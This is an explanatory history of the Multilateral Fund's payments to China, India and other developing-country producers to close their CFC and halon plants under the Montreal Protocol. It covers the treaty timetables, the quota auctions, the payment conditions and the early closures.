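# Paying Producers to Close: CFC and Halon Plant Buyouts in Developing Countries

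## Who made CFCs and halons in developing countries, and why were they paid to stop?

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and halons are synthetic chemicals that destroy ozone, the gas in the upper atmosphere that screens out much of the sun's ultraviolet light. In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to limit these chemicals, and they later agreed to stop making them altogether. Developing countries got more time. From the late 1990s, an international fund paid the developing countries that still produced the chemicals, mainly China and India, to shut their plants. Each deal, called a production sector agreement, was a contract between the fund's governing body and a government that set a fixed total payment and a timetable for closing the national industry.

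### The chemicals and the damage

CFCs contain only chlorine, fluorine and carbon. They do not burn and react with almost nothing, and industry used them widely. Kelly (2004), in *The Multilateral Fund for the Implementation of the Montreal Protocol*, an evaluation for the World Bank, lists their main uses. Manufacturers used CFC-12 in refrigerators, air conditioners, aerosol cans and foams, and hospitals and factories sterilised equipment with it. CFC-11 had similar uses in foams, aerosols and industrial refrigeration, while CFC-113 was a solvent. Halons, which contain bromine, were used to put out fires.

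The stability that made CFCs useful also lets them drift intact into the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom takes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, leaving ordinary oxygen, and then gives up that atom to a loose oxygen atom. The chlorine is unchanged and can go on to destroy more ozone. F. Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina recognised the danger from CFCs in 1974. Bromine from halons works in the same way but does more harm per tonne, so treaty officials count in ODP tonnes, which are tonnes multiplied by ozone-depleting potential. CFC-11 has a potential of 1 by definition, halon-1211 has 3 and halon-1301 has 10. Ozone loss lets more ultraviolet light reach the ground, which causes more skin cancer, weakens immune systems, and damages crops and ocean life, according to IISD's *Summary report, 29 November* (1999), a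 record of that year's treaty meeting in Beijing.

### Two timetables

The 1987 text required industrialised countries only to halve their CFC production and consumption by 1999. It had a separate rule, in Article 5, for developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person per year. These "Article 5 countries" could delay each step by ten years. In 1990 governments moved the industrialised countries' target to a complete stop in 2000, which put the Article 5 deadline at 2010. Two years later they brought the industrialised date forward again, to 1996, and left the other where it was. That is why the gap in UNEP's *Annex A* timetable is fourteen years at the end and not ten. (UNEP is the United Nations Environment Programme, which hosts the treaty's secretariat.)

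| CFC limits | Industrialised countries | Article 5 countries |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1986 | average of 1995–97 |
| Freeze at baseline | July 1989 | July 1999 |
| First cut | 75%, January 1994 | 50%, January 2005 |
| Second cut | none | 85%, January 2007 |
| End, apart from essential uses | January 1996 | January 2010 |

The limits cover production and consumption separately, with consumption defined as production plus imports minus exports. For halons, Article 5 countries had to freeze both in 2002, halve them in 2005 and end them in 2010. Between July 1999 and January 2005, the treaty required a CFC-producing country only to keep its output at or below its 1995–97 average.

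### The producers

By the time of the Article 5 freeze, most of the world's old CFC industry had gone. Governments' reports to UNEP show that production in industrialised countries fell from about 1,002,000 ODP tonnes in the baseline year to 47,500 in 1997. Article 5 countries made about twice as much that year. The treaty's expert body, the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP), gives the breakdown for 1997 in its *Assessment of the Funding Requirement for the Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund* (1999).

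| Country | CFC production, 1997 (ODP tonnes) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| China | 50,324 | 50% |
| India | 23,658 | 23% |
| Brazil | 9,362 | 9% |
| Mexico | 8,431 | 8% |
| Venezuela | 5,663 | 6% |
| Argentina | 3,200 | 3% |
| North Korea (1996 figure) | 242 | under 1% |

China had many CFC plants, India had four CFC companies, and in a few of the smaller producing countries a single firm made the entire national output. China also made practically all the halons, 45,196 of the 45,517 ODP tonnes that Article 5 countries reported in 1997. Chinese halon output had doubled in three years, and its potential to deplete ozone was now nearly as great as that of the country's CFCs.

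India also exported around 60 percent of its ozone-depleting chemicals in 1998, according to a figure Kelly cites, and only China exported more. Closing plants in either country therefore affected the countries that imported from them. Mongolia, for example, bought its CFCs from Russia and China. Kelly quotes an official there who expected no more CFC-12 from Russia after production stopped in 2000 and was already preparing importers for the end of Chinese supplies.

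### The Fund, the Committee and the Bank

The 1987 treaty had no fund for developing countries. Governments created the Multilateral Fund in London in 1990, and it began interim operations the next year. Industrialised countries refill it every three years; for 1997–99 the sum was $466 million. An Executive Committee decides how to spend the money. According to the Fund, the parties to the treaty elect seven developed and seven developing countries to the Committee each year. The Committee decides by consensus, so in practice donors and recipients can veto each other. The Fund still operates, and TEAP (2026) estimated the cost of its next refill. The estimates again include closing plants, this time for HCFCs, the less harmful chemicals that replaced many CFCs.

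Four implementing agencies carry out projects for the Committee, and the World Bank handled most production closures. It helped governments prepare their plans, held the Fund's money in trust, signed the grant agreements and supervised the work. By 2004, Kelly counted about six production sector plans that the Bank was handling, covering CFCs, halons and carbon tetrachloride, the raw material for the most common CFCs.

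The Fund pays "incremental cost", the extra cost that a country or firm bears because it complies with the Protocol. This is fairly easy to work out for a refrigerator factory. The firm needs new equipment and perhaps a more expensive refrigerant, and the Fund covers the difference, less any savings. A firm that makes only CFCs has no such difference to measure, because complying means closing the business. The parties addressed this in 1990 in their list of eligible costs, UNEP's *Annex IV*. It includes the cost of "premature retirement or enforced idleness" of plant that had made controlled substances, provided that new or converted capacity for substitutes did not replace it. This provision is the legal basis for every buyout in this history. The list also told the Committee to prefer the cheapest effective option, consider other uses for the plant and watch for double counting. The Committee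 could also set cut-off dates for eligible capacity, which could discourage firms from building plants in order to be paid to close them.

### Why producers as well as users?

The Fund could have spent everything on the factories that used CFCs and let the producers run out of customers. Something like that was under way in the mid-1990s. According to TEAP's 1999 assessment, CFC consumption in Article 5 countries fell by a fifth between 1995 and 1997, from about 159,000 to 126,000 ODP tonnes, while their production rose slightly, from 99,800 to 100,600 tonnes. The entire reduction was in imports from industrialised countries. That could not go on much longer, because TEAP expected Article 5 production alone to exceed Article 5 demand in 1999.

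When a grant from the Fund helps a foam factory convert, the factory stops buying CFC-11 and leaves the producer with a surplus. The producer has already paid for its plant and earns nothing if the plant sits idle. It therefore has good reason to keep running as long as the price covers raw materials, power and wages, and to cut the price until it finds another buyer. Cheaper CFC-11 gives the next foam factory less reason to convert. It also makes that conversion more expensive for the Fund, because the price gap between CFC-11 and its substitute can count as an incremental cost.

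There is decent evidence that this problem arose in practice. UNEP's *Report of the Nineteenth Meeting of the Open-Ended Working Group* (1999) records a warning from the head of UNEP that world production capacity for ozone-depleting substances already far exceeded demand. The leaders of the expert panels also listed low prices among the obstacles facing Article 5 countries. Even a paid phase-out could fail to raise prices if it went slowly. TEAP found that, under the schedule of halon cuts China had already agreed to, China would still have 4,000 to 5,000 ODP tonnes a year more than it needed, while all other Article 5 countries together used about 3,500. TEAP did not expect prices to rise, or other governments to feel much pressure to set up halon banks, which collect and reuse old stocks.

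HCFCs now show the same pattern. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaigning group, calculated in a briefing for the Executive Committee that over-production could supply 1.7 years of consumption at the limit in force from 2025 (EIA, 2025).

Closing the plants first creates the opposite problem, a shortage. Refrigerators and air conditioners last for many years, and their owners need refrigerant for repairs whether or not anyone still makes it legally. TEAP compared expected demand with a likely schedule of closures and found that Article 5 countries would run short from 2004 if they relied only on their own plants. In 2005 the gap would be 14,800 ODP tonnes, about a quarter of demand. A gradual rise in CFC prices gives users a reason to convert, or at least to recover and recycle what they have, so TEAP did not regard higher prices as bad in themselves. The danger is a rise so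 steep that buyers who cannot convert in time turn to smugglers.

Smuggling was already going on in 1999, as the head of UNEP told the Geneva meeting, even though there was a worldwide glut. It can happen without a global shortage if the chemical is scarce and expensive in some countries while plants in others still make it cheaply. Industrialised countries created that scarcity at home in 1996, when they stopped production with a great deal of old equipment still in use. Their experience is probably the best argument against closing supply in one place while leaving demand there and plants elsewhere untouched.

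That was the argument for doing both at once and timing the closures so that CFCs became only slightly scarce. The World Bank (2013) later made the same argument for HCFCs in a press release on the first stage of China's HCFC closures. It said a smaller Chinese supply would help more than 130 programmes to cut use in other developing countries, which bought nearly half of China's output. The Bank helped design the closure plan, so it was not a neutral judge, but the trade figures support its reasoning.

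Producers were also much easier to find than users, who included many small workshops. By 2004, Kelly saw these workshops as the hardest remaining part of the phase-out. Kelly's evaluation found phase-out relatively efficient where there were few producers and the government enforced its rules, with China as the main example. But China also used regulations, pricing policies and penalties, so its record does not clearly show what the payments achieved on their own.

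### Why not simply ban production?

Paying the producers may not have been necessary, since a government can close a plant by law, as industrialised governments did. European Union rules ended CFC production by January 1995, a year before the treaty deadline (European Commission, 1998). No equivalent of the Multilateral Fund compensated the European, American or Japanese owners. Article 5 governments had accepted their own deadline, so a critic could fairly ask why donors should pay for closures that the treaty already required. The firms had also known since 1990 at the latest that production would have to end.

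But the comparison makes the ban look better than it was, because many of the big Western producers sold the substitutes, often under patent, and so gained a new market when they lost the old one. Kelly found that chemical companies in developed countries had done most of the research and development on alternatives. A CFC maker in India or Venezuela could expect to lose its product and then either see its customers buy the replacement from DuPont or pay for a licence to make it. Delegates from developing countries complained at the Geneva meeting about too little technology transfer, and one reported a concern that some governments were forcing particular technologies on others. DuPont, the French producer Elf Atochem and Navin Fluorine, one of India's four producers, all had observers at that meeting.

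Producers in industrialised countries had not closed completely either. Both the Protocol and the European rules allowed exports to meet the "basic domestic needs" of developing countries. TEAP estimated these exports at about 27,000 ODP tonnes in 1997 and warned that ending them early might make the remaining Western plants unprofitable.

Russia had no Article 5 grace period and was supposed to stop making CFCs in 1996 with other industrialised countries, but it did not. According to UNEP's *Report of the 10th Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol*, from 1998, Russian plants accounted for nearly half of the world's CFC capacity, and the World Bank had started a special initiative to shut them. Donors therefore ended up paying for closures in an industrialised country as well, through the Global Environment Facility because Russia could not draw on the Multilateral Fund.

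The strongest reply to the critic is how the Article 5 countries came to join the treaty. China and India had held out for full payment of the incremental costs of ending both consumption and production. Kelly reports that, at London in 1990, their ratification was conditional on a commitment to raise the interim fund for 1991–93 from $160 million to $240 million. They had a reasonable argument about fairness, because the industrialised countries made ten times as many CFCs in 1986 as all Article 5 countries together made in 1997. They also had leverage, because two such large countries could have stayed outside the treaty and kept expanding production while everyone else cut back.

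The effect of the money is less certain than this account implies. The Protocol also restricts trade with countries that stay outside it, which gave an exporter like India a reason to join with or without a fund. Kelly credits the offer of money with bringing both countries in, and the timing supports that, but there was no test of whether the trade restrictions alone would have been enough.

The treaty includes this bargain. Under paragraph 5 of UNEP's *Article 5*, as amended in London, developing countries' compliance "will depend upon the effective implementation of the financial co-operation". A government that has taken all practicable steps but still cannot comply because the money or technology has not come may notify the secretariat. The parties then cannot start non-compliance proceedings against it until their next meeting, which can extend the delay. The 2010 deadline is therefore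 a weaker basis for a ban without payment than it first appears, since donors who refused to pay would have given Article 5 governments a lawful excuse for missing it.

Donors had promised to meet "agreed incremental costs" but had not committed to any particular price, so the costs for a plant with years of profitable life left still had to be agreed.

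## What did China agree to close, and how did it share out the cuts?

China made two deals with the Fund. In November 1997 the Executive Committee approved, in principle, $62 million to end the production and use of halons. In March 1999 it agreed to pay another $150 million, over ten years, to close all of the country's CFC capacity. The money went to the government, which decided which plants would shut, in what order and for how much, mainly through production quotas and a yearly auction.

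### Why the Fund stopped paying plant by plant

Earlier grants had gone to single projects. A Chinese company that made or used ozone-depleting chemicals wrote a proposal, an implementing agency took it to the Committee, and the company received money for its own conversion. The World Bank had three such projects in China from 1993 to 1995, and the third grouped companies together. The World Bank (2014) described this method as slow, expensive and unable to control national output. A grant could close one production line while another company opened a new one. China's use of the chemicals grew by over 12 percent a year between 1986 and 1997.

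China missed the voluntary targets it had set itself for 1996. Production was 94 percent over target and consumption 65 percent over, according to Zhao and Ortolano's 2003 article, *The Chinese Government's Role in Implementing Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, which draws on interviews with Chinese officials. Zhao and Ortolano blame both weak administration and the method of funding. Most of the government's approximately 30 rules on ozone-depleting chemicals were circulars, the lowest rank of Chinese regulation. The rules mainly restricted new factories and exempted existing ones, and few contained any penalty. Local environmental bureaus, which normally enforce national environmental rules, had almost no part in this work before 1997. Some bureau officials suspected that the national environment agency had excluded them to control the Fund's money. The data were also poor. The industrial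 ministries that collected them had a reason to overstate how much their factories used, since higher use could bring larger grants.

In 1995 the Fund's secretariat introduced an alternative, the sector plan. A government receives one fixed sum for a whole industry and promises to meet yearly national targets, and the Committee releases the money as the country meets them. If a new plant opens, the government must make a matching cut elsewhere. This made the Chinese government responsible for dealing with expansion, which it was much better placed to do than the donors.

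Chinese officials liked the idea because it let the environment agency choose which companies to pay, and because a plan lasting many years gave China a firmer claim on future money. The Fund had been nearly $10 million short of what it needed for eligible projects in December 1994, and the officials feared that donors would lose interest once the developing countries had joined the treaty. The Committee had also had trouble with the old method, and in 1999 it encouraged agencies and governments to use sector plans to get around project delays.

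### The halon plan

Halons came first because they destroy so much ozone per tonne. The US Environmental Protection Agency advised on the plan's policies and rules. According to UNEP's *Report of the Executive Committee to the Tenth Meeting of the Parties* (1998), the Committee paid $12.4 million for the first year and approved a second instalment of $9.7 million in November 1998. Within about a year of the deal, it had therefore committed more than a third of the $62 million China could receive. The rest depended on annual programmes and on China keeping to its schedule.

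The plan set different end dates for the two main halons. The World Bank's record of the project that carried out the Chinese plans, *CN ODS IV PHASE OUT PRJ*, lists these dates and the output figures below.

| Chemical | Chinese output, 1997 (ODP tonnes) | Approximate weight (tonnes) | End date in the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halon-1211 | 34,932 | 11,600 | 1 January 2006 |
| Halon-1301 | 6,280 | 630 | 1 January 2010 |

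Halon-1211, the usual filling of hand-held extinguishers, made up 85 percent of the damage, and China agreed to end it four years before the treaty deadline. Halon-1301 is the gas in fixed systems that flood a room or an engine compartment, where a substitute often means a new system. Chinese plants made little of it, so a later date cost the ozone layer less. (The two figures add up to about 4,000 ODP tonnes less than TEAP's total for Chinese halons in the same year, which gives some idea of how rough the data were.)

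China cut halon production and use together. The Committee's halon approvals in the year to November 1998, most of them for China, were meant to remove 16,565 ODP tonnes of production and 16,466 of use. China had become a net exporter of halons in 1997. Cutting production along with use kept the export surplus that TEAP had predicted from growing each time an extinguisher factory converted from halons, though it did not remove the surplus.

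Zhao and Ortolano report that in 1999 China's halon production and use were both about 44 percent below their 1995–97 average. The treaty required only a freeze at that average, starting in 2002.

### What China had to show before each payment

China and the World Bank signed the *Ozone Projects Trust Fund Grant Agreement* (1997) on 5 December 1997, three weeks after the Committee approved the halon plan. The agreement capped the grant at $100 million, which left room for other industries to join.

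One condition for the agreement to take effect was a Chinese regulation, acceptable to the Bank, that set production quotas for halons. China therefore could not draw any money until it had a legal limit on production. This order makes sense because paying one factory to close does little good if its competitors can legally make up the lost production.

Each year the environment agency had to submit a programme for the industry. The programme set out the starting and target levels of output, the regulations the government would use, the action planned at individual companies and the money available. The money for the cuts themselves then came in three parts.

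| Part of the year's money | What China had to show |
|---|---|
| First 50% | The Bank and the Committee had approved the programme. The previous year's output was within its target, or had reached no more than 80% of the target after nine months |
| Next 30% | The previous year's output was within its target. Companies had signed contracts that would together achieve the current year's target. China had sent a progress report |
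| Last 20% | China had sent another progress report and an independent audit of the previous year |

The tests of past performance did not apply in an industry's first year. The nine-month rule was a practical concession that let the agency begin signing contracts before the year's figures were complete. The main difference from the old projects was that the test measured national output. A company could fulfil its contract and China could still lose the next instalment if other companies had produced too much.

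Enforcement was weaker in the final year. Each year's audit put part of the next year's money at risk, but no instalment followed the final year's audit. The Bank could demand repayment of money that China had spent on the wrong things, but that power did not cover production restarting after the last payment.

China took a risk as well. The Bank had to pay only if it had received the money from the Committee, and the Committee depended on donors who often paid late. In November 1999, donors still owed $124 million for the years up to 1998.

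### The CFC agreement

The second deal was more than twice as large. UNEP's *Report of the Executive Committee to the Eleventh Meeting of the Parties* (1999) states that China would receive $150 million over ten years for "the phased reduction and closure of the entire CFC production capacity". The terms were proposed by the Committee's subgroup on production, whose members were Brazil, Canada, China, India, Italy and the United States. China therefore helped to draft its own deal, alongside India, which was about to ask for a similar one. The price was a negotiated total for the whole industry, and the Committee did not itself set a price for each factory.

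The $150 million total was a very large commitment for the Fund, equal to about 15 percent of all the income it had received since 1991 and nearly as much as all the donors had pledged for 1999. The Fund had less than $20 million available in November 1999, so the donors could hardly have paid except in instalments, which also gave them some hold over China's behaviour. The first two instalments came to $21.8 million, leaving $128.2 million for the remaining years.

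The donors mostly paid for China to cut CFC production sooner than the treaty required. The agreement had the government lower the national ceiling every year, beginning well before the treaty's first real cut. The donors gained most in the first five or six years, when China would otherwise only have had to keep to the freeze. The yearly cuts also avoided a sudden halving of output in January 2005, which would have been difficult for the government to enforce and for CFC users to absorb.

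Zhao and Ortolano found that China's CFC production in 1999 was only slightly below the freeze level, although its CFC use was about 17 percent below it.

### How a national ceiling became closed plants

In 1998 the environment agency's office for the treaty set up special teams for halons, CFC production and several industries that used the chemicals, and brought in staff from the industrial ministries. This was probably wise, because officials at the Ministry of Chemical Industry had worried about closures when China was deciding whether to join the treaty. Most of the companies making ozone-depleting chemicals had only just started up at the time.

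Each year, the government divided the national ceiling into quotas for individual producers. A plant could not legally make more than its quota. The total of the quotas fell each year with the ceiling.

A producer could sell its quota to another CFC maker or to the government. Suppose, to use invented figures, that an old plant has a quota of 500 tonnes and a modern one has 5,000. The old plant may not earn enough to cover its staff and maintenance. If it sells its quota to the modern plant and closes, the modern plant can make all 5,500 tonnes at a lower cost, and national output stays the same. If the government buys the 500 tonnes and cancels them, national output falls. Trading between companies doesn't directly help the ozone layer, but it lets the industry shrink by closing whole plants, whereas a uniform cut would leave many of them running half empty.

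The agency used an auction to choose whom to pay for cuts. In the halon auction, according to Zhao and Ortolano, each participating producer offered once a year to close all or part of its production lines at a price in yuan per kilogram, weighted by ozone-depleting potential. The agency accepted the cheapest offers first and continued until that year's money ran out. It paid each winner its asking price, and in return the winner closed or converted its lines. The World Bank describes the same annual bidding as the general method for the Chinese plans, including those for the industries that used the chemicals.

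In this example, again with invented figures, the agency has 50 million yuan. One factory offers to give up 2,000 ODP tonnes at 10 yuan a kilogram, a second offers 1,500 at 12 yuan, and a third offers 2,500 at 15 yuan. The first offer costs 20 million yuan and the second 18 million, which leaves enough for 800 of the third factory's tonnes. The third factory can close part of its capacity now and bid again next year.

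Competition seems to have done less to keep companies' bids close to their true costs than Zhao and Ortolano argue. A bidder that is paid its own asking price gains nothing by asking only for its costs, so it has good reason to guess what its rivals will ask and bid just below them. In the example, the first factory could have asked for 14 yuan and still won. An auction that paid every winner the price of the first rejected offer would have given a small bidder less reason to bid above its costs, though it might have cost the agency more in some years. The companies also bid every year, which let them learn from earlier prices, and the number of possible bidders fell as plants closed.

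The auction was still an improvement on the old method because even an inflated bid had to beat other bids. Previously, each company submitted its own estimate of its costs, and no rival was offering to do the same job for less.

Quotas and payments also affected each other. A producer deciding on its bid had to consider what its quota was worth, either in future CFC sales or in a sale to another company. As the national ceiling came down, CFCs became scarcer and each tonne of quota probably became more valuable, so producers would tend to ask more for giving it up. But the final ban would apply even to producers that chose not to take part in the auction, so a producer that held out for a better offer risked ending up with a worthless quota and no payment.

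After the auction, the agency signed a contract with each winning company. The World Bank agreement defines these contracts as promises to pay a stated amount for each unit of reduction. Local environmental bureaus could then check on the companies. From 1997, the national agency had the bureaus collect data and enforce the rules, and it used their figures to cross-check the ministries' reports.

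The new system appears to have worked faster than the old one. Zhao and Ortolano report that halon and CFC projects finished on time under the sector plans, while earlier projects had usually run late. Their source is the environment agency's own bulletin, and the agency had an interest in showing that the new method worked. Zhao and Ortolano also credit the quotas and the auction with much of the fall in output from 1998. But the local bureaus began their work at nearly the same time, so it is hard to separate the effect of the payments from the effect of having inspectors near the factories.

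### Who received the money?

The grant agreement allowed a management fee of 3 percent of each year's money. The environment agency could take up to half of the fee, and the rest went to one or more outside agencies that the government hired to help run the work at individual companies. On the $62 million halon plan, the fee would come to $1.86 million, with at most $930,000 for the environment agency.

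Producers received somewhat less than the remaining 97 percent, by an amount that depended on each annual programme. The same grant also paid for consultants and training, and in the halon plan it went to companies that used halons as well as those that made them. Some of the companies belonged to the state, so the division between companies and the state was not clear.

The agreement reserved no money for dismissed workers or for new products. Companies were paid according to the tonnes they gave up, and once they had carried out their contracts, they could presumably spend the money on redundancy pay, a new production line or debts. Some help with substitutes came separately, as technical assistance for Chinese research into alternatives. This arrangement was simple to run and left spending decisions to the people who knew the factories. But it gave workers no dedicated protection, which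 is a real gap in a scheme meant to close their workplaces.

The environment agency gained more than the fee. By 1999 its treaty office had more than 40 staff, half of them temporary, when the whole agency employed about 200. Zhao and Ortolano write that the power to allocate the Fund's money, and the equipment, training and foreign travel that came with it, gave the office a motive to do the work well. This may have been among the most useful effects of the money, because it gave one part of the Chinese government a strong interest in closing factories that other parts had wanted to protect.

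### Finishing early

China later agreed to stop in mid-2007, two and a half years before the treaty deadline. The World Bank lists an accelerated phase-out of CFCs and halons among the plans that the Fund paid for through the project, but doesn't give a separate price for it. The Fund's grants for the whole project came to $440 million, of which $212 million was for the original halon and CFC deals. The rest covered the early finish as well as carbon tetrachloride, foam, refrigeration and several other industries.

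Chinese officials had favoured early action since the 1990s because they expected it to cost less in the end and did not trust the donors to keep paying. By 2007 they also had less production to give up, because the treaty had limited it since January of that year to 15 percent of the baseline, or roughly 7,500 ODP tonnes a year judging by 1997 output. On that basis, stopping in July avoided about 18,000 ODP tonnes, a little over four months of production at the 1997 rate. The early finish helped, but most of the benefit of the Chinese closures came from the cuts before it.

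In late June, the environment agency banned CFC production from 1 July, apart from exempted uses, and gave companies until 15 August to demolish their CFC equipment, according to Reuters' *China moves to outlaw CFCs* (2007). Demolition mattered because an intact plant is easy to restart. Xinhua's *China bans production and import of ozone depleting substances* (2007) reported that the ban also covered imports and halons. A deputy head of the agency told Xinhua that China had disposed of about 100,000 tons of CFCs and 80,000 tons of halons since 1991. Those totals are far above what Chinese plants made in any one year. They roughly equal the sum of the cuts in production and the cuts in use, which counts many of the same tonnes twice.

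Officials held a ceremony on 1 July to mark the closures. UNEP's *China Closes Ozone Depleting Chemical Plants* (2007) announced that five of the six remaining plants had shut that day, and that 31 CFC and halon factories had already closed with support from the World Bank and the Fund. Annual CFC production would fall to about 550 tonnes, from a peak of 55,000 in 1998. The World Bank's later account says all six plants closed that day. UNEP's version is more likely to be right, because it explains where the remaining 550 tonnes would come from, and the Bank's project record makes an exception for essential uses.

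### What stayed open

The remaining CFCs were for metered-dose inhalers, the pocket sprays that people with asthma use. An inhaler is a medicine, and a manufacturer cannot change the propellant without testing the new version and getting approval for it. China therefore needed a separate plan for inhalers, which UNIDO's *Third Progress Report and Final Progress Report* covers. (UNIDO, the UN Industrial Development Organization, is another of the Fund's implementing agencies.)

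Other medicinal aerosols used about 485 ODP tonnes of CFCs a year in 2003–05. The World Bank recorded their consumption as zero in May 2013, although manufacturers were still using stockpiled CFCs while they waited for approval of new formulas. This was possible because the treaty counts stockpiled CFCs in the year they were produced or imported.

Raw materials were also exempt. The treaty's limits do not count a chemical that a factory turns completely into something else, on the reasoning that very little of it escapes. UNEP therefore announced that China had ended halon production for "emissive use", meaning uses that eventually release the chemical into the air. Chemical companies could still make halon-1301 as a feedstock for products such as the insecticide fipronil. Carbon tetrachloride also remained legal for certain industrial processes, for which Chinese plants made about 259 ODP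 tonnes in 2010.

These exemptions were small compared with the production that had closed, but they left some Chinese plants with the equipment and skills to make the chemicals. Inspectors had to distinguish permitted production from forbidden production, which became more urgent when illegal CFC-11 appeared after 2012. Meanwhile, the closures left India among the leading CFC producers in Asia.

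## What did India and the smaller producers agree to?

India made its deal eight months after China. Negotiators settled the terms on 1 October 1999, and the Executive Committee approved them at its Beijing meeting in late November. According to UNEP, India would receive $82 million over ten years to close all of its CFC production and, eventually, its HCFC production.

The main recipients were four private companies. Down To Earth's *To fix the hole* (2000), an article in an Indian environmental magazine, names them as SRF, Gujarat Fluorochemicals, Navin Fluorine and Chemplast. (Navin Fluorine belonged to the Mafatlal group, so some accounts list it as Mafatlal Industries, and Chemplast's full name was Chemplast Sanmar.)

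India joined the treaty in 1992, and its environment ministry set up an office called the ozone cell to run the phase-out, according to Mongabay India's *The journey of phasing out ozone depleting substances* (2025). At first, the government sought grants only for the industries that used the chemicals. The producers resented this, Business Standard reported, because the government still expected them to stop making CFCs. The ministry then decided in principle to seek money for them too. India first requested $250 million, and the two sides argued over the sum for four years.

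India also had a seat on the Committee that approved its deal, and A. Bagai, the director of the ozone cell, was vice-chairman at the Beijing meeting. The Committee decided by consensus, so the donors could still have refused, but India's officials knew the Fund's finances and China's terms from serving on it.

### Payments and limits

The payments depended on India keeping its CFC output within a yearly ceiling. The first year's ceiling was in effect the treaty's freeze. The limit for 1999 was 22,588 tonnes, according to edie's *India gets $82 million to help get rid of CFCs*, which draws on an Indian government statement.

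The table lists the payments that Down To Earth reported alongside the treaty's limits. It uses 22,588 tonnes as an approximation of India's 1995–97 average. The agreement set its own ceiling for each year, while the treaty required cuts in output in 2005, 2007 and 2010.

| Years | Treaty limit on India's CFC output (tonnes a year) | Scheduled payments |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 22,600 | $12 million |
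| 2000–01 | 22,600 | $22 million |
| 2002–04 | 22,600 | $18 million |
| 2005–06 | 11,300 | $12 million |
| 2007–09 | 3,400 | $18 million |
| From 2010 | 0 | none |

By the end of 2001, India was due $34 million, or 41 percent of the total, three years before the treaty required any cut below the freeze. The first $12 million bought very little reduction. India had made 23,658 ODP tonnes in 1997, so it had to cut production by less than 5 percent to reach the 1999 figure, and 1999 was nearly over when the Committee approved the payment.

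One argument for paying early is that a company that will lose its main product has to invest in something else well before its sales stop. But donors can't use money they have already paid to influence what companies do later. From 2005, when the large cuts began, the Fund had $30 million left to withhold, in yearly instalments of $6 million. That was probably enough to matter to four companies, though each instalment was small compared with what it would have cost the donors if India had kept its plants running.

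The first payment came to $12.96 million, including the fee for the World Bank, which ran the project. That was about two-thirds of what the Fund had available that week. The Committee agreed to give the Indian deal high priority for funding, so other projects might have to wait.

### Four companies and one ceiling

China had many CFC plants, so it could hold an auction to decide which to close. An auction would have worked badly in India. Its four companies had competed for years and would have known a good deal about each other's costs. Each would also have known that the government could not meet its target without buying from at least some of them, so they could have asked for high prices without discussing it.

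The agreement let the Indian government decide how to carry out the cuts and made it responsible for managing them. It set one national ceiling for each year and provided one sum of money, and four companies had to share both. Down To Earth's *CFC phase out* (2000) describes the money as compensation for the losses the companies would suffer in meeting the yearly ceilings. On that principle, each company's share of the payment should match its share of the cut.

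Suppose, hypothetically, that the ceiling falls by 2,000 tonnes and one of the four companies makes 30 percent of the national output. If all four cut in proportion, that company gives up 600 tonnes and can claim 30 percent of the year's compensation. This is easy to defend to the other three, but it is wasteful because all four plants keep their staff and maintenance while making less and less. Closing the plants one at a time would cost less overall, but the government would have to choose which company goes first and pay it for years of lost sales while its rivals kept selling.

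The $82 million grant also covered a technical assistance programme run by the government, so the companies did not receive all of it. Their share would have averaged at most about $20 million each. Down To Earth expected the companies to spend the money on developing alternatives to CFCs, but compensation for lost sales normally belongs to the owners, who can spend it as they like. Some of the owners in China were public bodies, but in India the money went to private shareholders, which made the question of overpayment more awkward.

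Quotas can also benefit the companies they restrict. Four producers might like to limit supply and raise prices, but each is tempted to sell a little more than its share. A legal limit on each company's output prevents this. Chinese competition would normally have kept Indian prices down, but China was cutting its own output under a similar agreement. After the Indian deal, edie reported, 71 percent of CFC production in developing countries and former communist economies was due to close. TEAP, the treaty's expert panel, expected a shortage in developing countries from 2004, so in the last few years of production an Indian producer could hope to earn more on each tonne it sold while also being paid for the tonnes it gave up.

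A ten-year phase-out also meant up to ten more years of pollution from the plants themselves. Trellis, a news site on business and the environment, reported that the four companies later agreed to introduce cleaner production methods while they were still making CFCs, in a programme that the government and UNEP launched together. This was sensible for the people living nearby, but it also meant new investment at sites whose CFC production was due to end by 2010.

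### Customers abroad

India exported most of the ozone-depleting chemicals it made. By the government's figures, Indians used less than 20 grams per person a year in 1995–97, when the treaty allowed developing countries up to 300.

The clearest reason India needed a separate production agreement is that exports count towards a country's production limit but not its consumption limit. India could have converted every refrigerator factory in the country and still missed its production target if the four companies had found enough buyers abroad. More than half of the industry's sales were exports, which a programme aimed only at Indian users would not have affected.

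It also meant that the cuts fell largely on people who had no part in the deal. A repair shop in another developing country that relied on Indian CFC-12 would find it scarcer and more expensive, whatever its own government had arranged. Some exports also posed a risk to countries that had already stopped. GEF Evaluation Office's *GEF Impact Evaluation of the Phase-Out of Ozone-Depleting Substances* (2009) describes a refrigerant recycling scheme in Slovenia that was partly meant to reduce demand for smuggled CFC-12. A World Bank report from 1999 had named Russia, China and India as possible sources. (The GEF is the Global Environment Facility.)

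### Stopping in August 2008

India ended CFC production on 1 August 2008, seventeen months before the treaty deadline and about a year after China. The Fund paid $3.17 million for the early finish, on top of the original $82 million.

UNEP's *Report of the Executive Committee of the Multilateral Fund* (2008) shows that the Committee approved the payment in principle in April, subject to conditions. The World Bank brought a draft agreement to the July meeting but withdrew it because the Indian government wanted more time to examine it. The Committee approved a revised version in November, more than three months after the August date by which production was supposed to stop. Deccan Herald, an Indian newspaper, later reported that India had met that date. The trade body ACMA gives 1 January 2010 for the end of CFCs in India, but that was the general treaty deadline, and ACMA uses it for several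 other chemicals.

How much the early finish helped depends on what the companies would otherwise have made. The treaty would have allowed India about 4,800 tonnes over those seventeen months. If the companies had made all of it, the Fund paid about 66 cents for each kilogram avoided. But UNEP lists the early finish as a phase-out of only 690 ODP tonnes, or $4.59 a kilogram. The original deal cost $3.63 for each kilogram of yearly output permanently ended. On UNEP's figure, the extra payment was poor value as a way of keeping CFCs out of the air, although closing earlier may also have reduced the cost of supervision and the risk of smuggling.

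At the same April meeting, the Committee also considered India's CFC consumption, which had exceeded the limit in a separate agreement by 2,181 tonnes over 2006 and 2007. The excess was more than three times the 690 tonnes that UNEP credits to the early finish. The Committee calculated a penalty, and the same group of delegates worked on both the excess consumption and the early closure.

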